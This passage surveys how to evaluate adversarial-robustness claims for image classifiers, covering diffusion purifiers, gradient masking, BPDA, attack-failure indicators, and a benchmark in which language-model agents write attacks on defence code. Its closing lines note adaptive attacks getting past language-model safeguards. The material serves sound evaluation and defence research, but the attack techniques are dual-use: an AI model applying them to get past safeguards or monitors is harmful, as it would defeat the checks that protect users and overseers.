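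An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is much more likely to succeed than one who can submit it only once. *DiffHammer* therefore counts an image as robust only if the classifier is right on all N purified copies, where N is usually 10. Suppose an altered image fools the defence on 20% of draws. The defence then has an 80% chance of withstanding one draw, but only a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of withstanding ten independent draws. Ten tries may be realistic for a login system that blocks users after repeated failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer can often try far more times.

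This stricter rule also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If the defence misclassifies a clean image on 5% of draws, ten draws will include at least one mistake about 40% of the time. Accuracy under attack should therefore be reported alongside clean accuracy measured by the same rule.

A defender can reduce the influence of lucky draws by purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. In the example with a 20% failure rate, a vote over 11 copies would be wrong about 1% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored partial robustness against attacks with a norm budget. They then reduced the voting defence's accuracy to about 0% with smooth, low-frequency changes spread over many pixels. That attack limits the change by perceptual similarity instead of an L∞ or L2 budget, so the result doesn't imply 0% accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

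### What remains when the noise is fixed?

Liu and Wei removed the randomness from the test by giving the attacker the same noise that the purifier would use. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 100 steps of noise, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when it was fixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

They attribute the difference to gradient masking. They argue that averaging over draws doesn't remove it, because the attacker optimises against the average purifier but then faces a single draw. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered accuracy only from 71.9% to 59.3%. The perturbations from averaging had a correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the noise the purifier actually used, compared with 0.08 for perturbations computed for different noise.

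This conclusion is too strong for a defence that draws new noise each time. An attacker who knows the noise can tailor the perturbation to it, so the true accuracy with known noise can't be higher than with unknown noise. Part of the difference between the two is therefore real protection, as long as the noise stays secret. Another part came from a weak attack, since Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% without knowing the noise. The 23.7% is the accuracy of a deterministic version of the defence, not an upper bound for the random one.

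The fixed-noise test does help explain why purification works at all. Liu and Wei found that purification moved altered images further from the clean originals, raising the average L2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6, mostly because of the random noise. This contradicts the usual explanation that the purifier brings them closer. When they held the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 around an image to a radius of 0.24. Two slightly different inputs therefore produced nearly the same output, which makes it harder for a perturbation to reach a class boundary.

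Adding more noise shrank small differences further and raised accuracy. With 10 steps of noise, small differences shrank to 55% of their size and the defence kept 0.1% accuracy. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) had also found that purifiers that add little noise are vulnerable, which they attributed to gradients that are easier to compute. The fixed-noise results suggest that the extra noise itself gives some protection, although a longer chain of steps is also harder to attack.

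*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses the same kind of test and reaches a harsher conclusion, that these models evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove perturbations. Liu and Wei report that DiffPure kept 16.8% accuracy in that test. An ordinary classifier keeps about 0% at this budget, so even 16.8% would be some improvement unless a stronger attack removes it.

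### Purifiers that optimise the image

Some newer purifiers adjust the image step by step to make it more probable under a diffusion model or another guide. If z is the current image, ℓ is the guide's loss and η is the step size, one update is

z′ = z − η · ∇ℓ(z)

An attacker who differentiates this update gets

∂z′/∂z = I − η · H

where I is the identity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. Common software treats ∇ℓ(z) as a constant unless the programmer asks otherwise, and H then disappears. Every update has the identity as its derivative, and so does the whole loop. The attacker has applied BPDA with the identity by accident.

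Suppose a classifier is ten times as sensitive to one pixel value as to another. The defence makes ten updates, each of which halves any change to the first value and leaves the second alone, so a change to the first shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. An L2 attack that uses the correct derivative therefore puts nearly all of its allowed change into the second value. If the derivative omits H, the attack puts nearly all of it into the first value and affects the classifier's output only about a ninth as much.

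*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier guided by the image-text model CLIP. The original evaluation had measured 91.1% and 88.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for CLIPure's two versions. With the missing term restored, AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0%.

Their own purifier, TARO, combines a diffusion model's estimates of the clean image at several noise levels. Estimates from heavier noise retain less of the perturbation but also less detail. The version with two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws per step, but that attack replaced the gradient through the purifier's loop with a one-step approximation. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.09%.

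A variant that adds a learned model of typical perturbations kept 87.50% accuracy in the full-loop test, so it deserves more attention. Its designers trained that model on generated attacks, which may make it less useful against unfamiliar ones. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, and PGD with the full gradient would be a more demanding test.

### More noise, or a different noise level for each image

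In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add far more noise than DiffPure does and pull the image back towards a randomly chosen point near the input during the early denoising steps. If they keep pulling until the last step, robust accuracy drops to nearly zero because the purifier rebuilds the perturbation. NADD needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, so they could compute full gradients. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step left NADD with 59.52% accuracy, compared with 55.82% for a purifier designed by Lee and Kim.

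NADD was tested much better than DiffPure originally was, but two of the paper's comparisons favour NADD. It beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only under AutoAttack, where its accuracy is 71.09%, nearly 12 points higher than under PGD. The paper also claims a record of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but the 42.15% it lists for Lee and Kim's purifier was measured with PGD. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that extra noise helps by misdirecting attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates, which would make the gradient less useful without necessarily removing adversarial examples. They leave attacks designed around their method to future work.

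*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise separately for each image, using the diffusion model's estimate of how unusual the image is. The paper gives a theoretical argument that this widens the range of images the purifier can produce. A wider range isn't evidence that the defence is robust, and an attacker may also be able to influence the noise level.

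### Compression that was hard to attack

Learned image compressors offer a cleaner test because many are deterministic. They discard detail and reconstruct the image from what is left. Some aim for the smallest error, while others invent plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, to make the result look realistic. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put such compressors in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with exact gradients. Against most of the compressors, they also tried BPDA, using either the identity or a network trained to imitate the compressor, and attacks designed to distort the reconstruction. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy under the strongest attack on each compressor. The Hyperprior row uses a related compressor, HiFiC, as its realistic version.

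| Compressor | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 16/255, less realistic | 16/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.00% | 1.80% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 2.90% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 4.10% | 7.98% |

MRIC and CRDR each have a setting that controls realism, so the comparison isolates the effect of realism well. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives inherent robustness and that gradient masking doesn't explain the results. The gradients clearly helped the attacks to some extent, since the same attacks cut accuracy to below 8% at 16/255. But most attacks had only ten PGD steps, and attacking a decoder that generates new texture may take more. The best result at 4/255 is close to the 39.11% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though their figure comes from a different attack.

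### Which claims had a thorough test?

The table lists the conditions behind the main figures. The compressor's figure is for ImageNet at 4/255, and the *DiffBreak* figure uses the stricter rule for success. The others are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A dash means no single number of steps applies.

| Defence and attack | Gradient | Draws per step | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
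| DiffPure, PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 200 | 46.84% |
| Diffusion purifiers, *DiffBreak* | Exact | Up to 128 | – | Below 17.19% |
| NADD, PGD | Exact | 20 | 200 | 59.52% |
| TARO, PGD | One-step approximation | 20 | 20 | 88.27% |
| TARO, AutoAttack | Exact | Several | – | 71.09% |
| MRIC, more realistic, PGD | Exact | None needed | 10 | 39.00% |

Whether 20 draws are enough depends on how much the gradient changes between draws. If gradients from two draws have a correlation of 0.08, like the perturbations that Liu and Wei compared, an average over 20 draws has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the true average gradient, and an average over 128 draws has about 0.96. Twenty draws therefore give a usable direction at each step, but more draws could strengthen the attack.

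Of the high figures for random purifiers, NADD's 59.52% comes from the most careful test, which used exact gradients and a long attack. It is still below the 66.01% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. That network needs no diffusion model when it classifies an image.

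## How can an evaluator tell that an attack was too weak?

An evaluator seldom knows a model's true robust accuracy, so they can't compare an attack's result with the correct figure. But they can check whether the attack behaves as a working attack must. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients in 2018, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) included them in a long checklist for testing defences.

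### What the warning signs prove

A white-box attack was too weak if it failed on an image where another method succeeded within the same perturbation budget. That method could be a transfer attack, a single FGSM step or even random noise, since a white-box attacker can use all of these too.

If the attack budget is unlimited, the attacker can change pixels to any valid values, and can even replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any classifier that gives more than one answer therefore has an adversarial example for every image, and an attack that succeeds on less than 100% of images has failed to find some of them.

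| Sign | What it proves | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack, a single step or random noise breaks images that the main attack missed | The main attack was too weak on those images | The gradient is misleading, so the attack missed other images too |
| Success falls as the budget grows | The attack was too weak at the larger budget, where all the smaller perturbations are still allowed | It was also too weak at the smaller budget |
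| Success stays level as the budget grows a lot | Nothing | The attack is stuck |
| An unlimited budget leaves some images unbroken | The attack misses examples that exist | It also misses some at the usual budget |
| More steps keep raising success | The shorter attack was too weak | The longer attack is too weak as well |

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), an ImageNet network's accuracy under PGD levelled off as the attack took more steps, falling from 48.7% after 5 steps to 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Stopping at 5 steps would have overstated robust accuracy by at least six points. But a level curve doesn't show that the attack is strong, since PGD's curve is also flat when a defence rounds every pixel.

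Some published evaluations contained a warning sign that their authors missed. Carlini points out that Sabre kept higher accuracy under 100 PGD steps than under one FGSM step, so FGSM must have broken images that PGD did not. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found similar signs of a weak attack with SODEF, the defence with a differential-equation layer. The label-only attack RayS did better against SODEF than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack. Giving AutoAttack more steps and restarts also lowered SODEF's accuracy by about nine points, but hardly changed the results for the other defences.

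### Passing the checks

Designers often run the same checks on their own defence and treat a pass as proof that its gradients are sound. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks for all five signs. A single PGD step left 76.31% accuracy and 20 steps left 43.65%. Perturbations from another adversarially trained network left 59.17%. Accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and reached 0% when the budget was effectively unlimited. For images that PGD had failed to break, 100 random points within the budget included no adversarial examples.

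The last check is very weak. If 3% of the points within the budget were adversarial, 100 random tries would miss them all about one time in twenty, and real adversarial examples usually make up a far smaller share. Athalye and colleagues had suggested at least 100,000 tries. The defence is a form of adversarial training, so its figure may well be about right, but these checks can't establish that.

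Some defences have passed checks for obfuscated gradients and then failed against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and concluded that the defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. In a later re-test, the paper's original PGD attack left the defence with 32.32% accuracy, while Auto-PGD left it with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%.

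*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that show none of the signs of a weak attack, even though their designers had overestimated their robustness. In these defences, one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pulls the attack in a poor direction. The attack still makes progress, so more steps and larger budgets help as they should, but it misses better perturbations. Such cases are consistent with the 2019 checklist, whose items Carlini and colleagues call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

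### Does Square Attack rule out obfuscated gradients?

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and some researchers conclude that obfuscated gradients therefore can't inflate AutoAttack's results. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, call such inflation unlikely for this reason. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) states that gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack. As recently as June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* counted it as a good sign that Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks.

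Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so bad gradients can't mislead it, but it can still be too weak to find what the gradient attacks missed. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was up to 70 points behind the best attack. If it finds no new adversarial examples, the gradients may be sound, or Square Attack may have failed too.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced a case where both kinds of attack fail. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. Every part was differentiable, and the denoiser had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. Yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, while a variant of BPDA fooled the models almost every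 time.

Square Attack had some success against a single model of this type. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three of them and chose one at random to answer each query. Square Attack keeps a change to the image if the margin shrinks. But two successive queries reach the same model only a third of the time, so the difference in margin mostly reflects the switch between models rather than the change to the image. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

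AutoAttack warns users when a model's outputs are random and recommends a version meant for such models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it leaves out Square Attack. RobustBench avoids this problem on its leaderboard by banning random models, but researchers who run AutoAttack themselves can still encounter it. Boytsov and colleagues admit that they overlooked the warning.

Square Attack can fail against deterministic models too, as it did against RobustBench's network with a differential-equation block. So the gradient attacks were certainly too weak if Square Attack succeeds more often than they do, but a lower success rate for Square Attack is little evidence that they were strong enough.

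### Six indicators inside the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine how an attack's search runs as well as how often it succeeds. They link six failures to automatic measurements and suggest a remedy for each failure.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a loss computed from the logits |
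| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | An image along the way fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
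| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the target | A closer stand-in or another loss |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Another loss |

Silent success sounds like a beginner's mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries.

The evaluator first checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on about ten images, because a full attack is pointless until both pass. After the full attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators and repeats the attack on any affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget.

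Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy under the original attack, two versions of Auto-PGD, and an attack that applies the suggested remedies. The attacks on JPEG compression in the first three columns are transfer attacks.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | With remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
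| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. On k-winners-take-all, some indicators still triggered after the remedies. These warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already broken an adversarially trained version of that defence almost completely. But Pintor and colleagues knew in advance that most of these evaluations were flawed, and they included only two sound ones as controls. Neither control triggered an indicator, but two are too few to show how often the indicators raise false alarms.

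Their next experiment suggests that false alarms do happen. With an unlimited budget, Auto-PGD failed on between two and ten of the ten images they tested for each of six recent defences. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The warning looks serious for one model, which kept 90% accuracy at 8/255 and withstood the unlimited attack on all ten images. The other five kept between 47% and 65% accuracy at 8/255, and later attacks have lowered the accuracy of similar adversarially trained models only slightly. Auto-PGD therefore probably works well enough on these five at 8/255 and struggles only in the much larger region that an unlimited budget allows.

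Pintor and colleagues also warn that an attack which triggers no indicator may still be too weak, since the indicators cover only known failures.

### Planting an adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues had recommended trying a new attack on models that the evaluator has broken on purpose. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a test that keeps most of the defence intact:

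1. Make many randomly altered copies of a test image well inside the budget, and one or more copies exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to put the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.
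5. Run the evaluator's attack on the unaltered image and see whether it changes the new layer's answer.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example, so a good attack must succeed. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the image. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random guessing with the same number of tries.

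The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner copies or by moving the class boundary closer to the edge copies. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Any attack would eventually pass if the test kept getting easier, so the comparison with random guessing matters.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find the planted image while avoiding detection. The second reverses the detector's output, so the attack must find an image the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

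Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on 13 published defences, and the original attack failed it for 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, but two were new cases. The first was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, where the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With this fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found it every time, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second was a detector, whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Attacking the classifier and detector together reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

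Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistake. The test can't detect this error because its new classifier starts with the right answer for every image. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

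Four of the 13 stronger attacks still failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the measured robustness and the paper's abstract says that the stronger attacks pass. Failing the test therefore means that a better attack probably exists, even if the current one is good enough to refute a claim of robustness. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the study doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound one. The test also replaces the defence's last layer, which removes any obstacle in the original layer, so an attack could pass the test and then fail on the real defence.

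### A worked evaluation

A hypothetical defence for CIFAR-10 adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel, rounds the result to the nearest 0.1 and passes it to an ordinary network. Its designers claim 60% robust accuracy against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, based on an attack with 20 PGD steps.

The evaluator first writes down what the attacker knows, which is the code and the distribution of the noise, but not the next random draw. The evaluator must also specify whether an attack on an image succeeds after one wrong answer or only if most of ten answers are wrong, and then measure accuracy on unaltered images under the same rule.

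The evaluator first runs plain PGD on ten images to diagnose the problem. The rounding makes the gradient zero, so the designers' 60% figure is not evidence of robustness. The evaluator then removes the noise and the rounding and runs PGD on the bare network. If accuracy doesn't drop to about 0%, the attack code has a bug, and there is no point in continuing until it is fixed. The images from this run can also be used in a transfer attack on the full defence with little extra computation.

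Averaging gradients over the noise doesn't help on its own, because every draw ends in rounding, which has a gradient of zero. The evaluator also needs BPDA, with the identity replacing rounding on the backward pass. The identity suits this defence unusually well because the noise smooths out the jumps, so the average rounded value rises with the pixel value at a slope within 2% of 1. If the defence added the noise after rounding, the jumps would remain and the identity would be a less accurate approximation.

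An evaluator can reasonably start with 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a margin loss, then double the steps, the draws and the restarts, one at a time. If doubling the steps lowers accuracy from 24% to 20%, it is worth doubling them again. If the next doubling only lowers it to 19.8%, the evaluator can move on to the next setting.

The stand-in may be poor even if the curve has levelled off, so the evaluator also tries Square Attack with several model outputs averaged for each candidate, a label-only attack, and the transferred images. If any of these succeeds on more than a few images where BPDA failed, the evaluator should recheck the stand-in and the loss. The evaluator also runs BPDA with no limit on the perturbation, and on planted examples. For the planted examples, the new layer has to be trained on several noisy draws of each copy.

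An evaluator who only wants to refute the claimed 60% can stop at 24%, since further work can only lower the figure. A good estimate requires continuing until neither more computation nor different attacks find new adversarial examples.

For the final figure, the evaluator saves the altered images, measures their distance from the originals with a separate program, and classifies them with fresh noise. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks broke it. If two attacks each break 40% of the images but have only half of those images in common, the combined success rate is 60%, and reporting either attack alone would omit a third of the broken images.

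An evaluation should report accuracy without an attack, under each attack and under all the attacks combined, along with the number of images, steps, draws and restarts. Accuracy at several budgets shows whether the attack eventually succeeds on every image. Testing the network without the defence under the same attack shows whether the defence adds anything. Publishing the code, the trained model and the altered images lets others check the result. The final figure should be described as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

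### How far can this be automated?

Software can already detect a zero gradient, count steps, keep the best image and double the settings. Choosing a stand-in or a loss for an unfamiliar defence is harder, and Pintor and colleagues say their remedies for the last two indicators are not easy to automate. They mention Adaptive AutoAttack, which tries many combinations of losses and settings. It beats AutoAttack but takes much more computation.

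Language-model agents can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified versions used as exercises in a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the budget. It breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half of its original value. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. An agent's success on the exercises is therefore a poor predictor of its success on real research code.

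An agent can't be expected to break every defence on the list, because some may be robust. A strong adversarially trained network often keeps more than half of its accuracy under attack. The threshold also misses some false claims. If a defence's designers report 80% robust accuracy and the agent reduces it to 50%, the claim is wrong, but the benchmark doesn't count this as a break.

The preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* shows where an earlier agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. It worked through four stages on the 51 real implementations:

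| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Make a single FGSM step work | 13 |
| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack had begun. No agent in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Later failures were closer to the mistakes of human evaluators. One agent replaced a non-differentiable part with a gradient that added up the pixels, which is nonzero but doesn't point in a useful direction. When the many-step attack stalled because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a fix. Giving the agents the published attack on a defence didn't help them much.

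These results are probably out of date. The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even Claude Opus 4 dates from the first half of 2025. Current agents write code far better, which should help most at the first stage, but newer runs are needed to test whether they also recognise a misleading gradient.

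Defences for language models face the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past most existing safeguards. *Claudini* (2026) presents automated attack search by AI agents as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.
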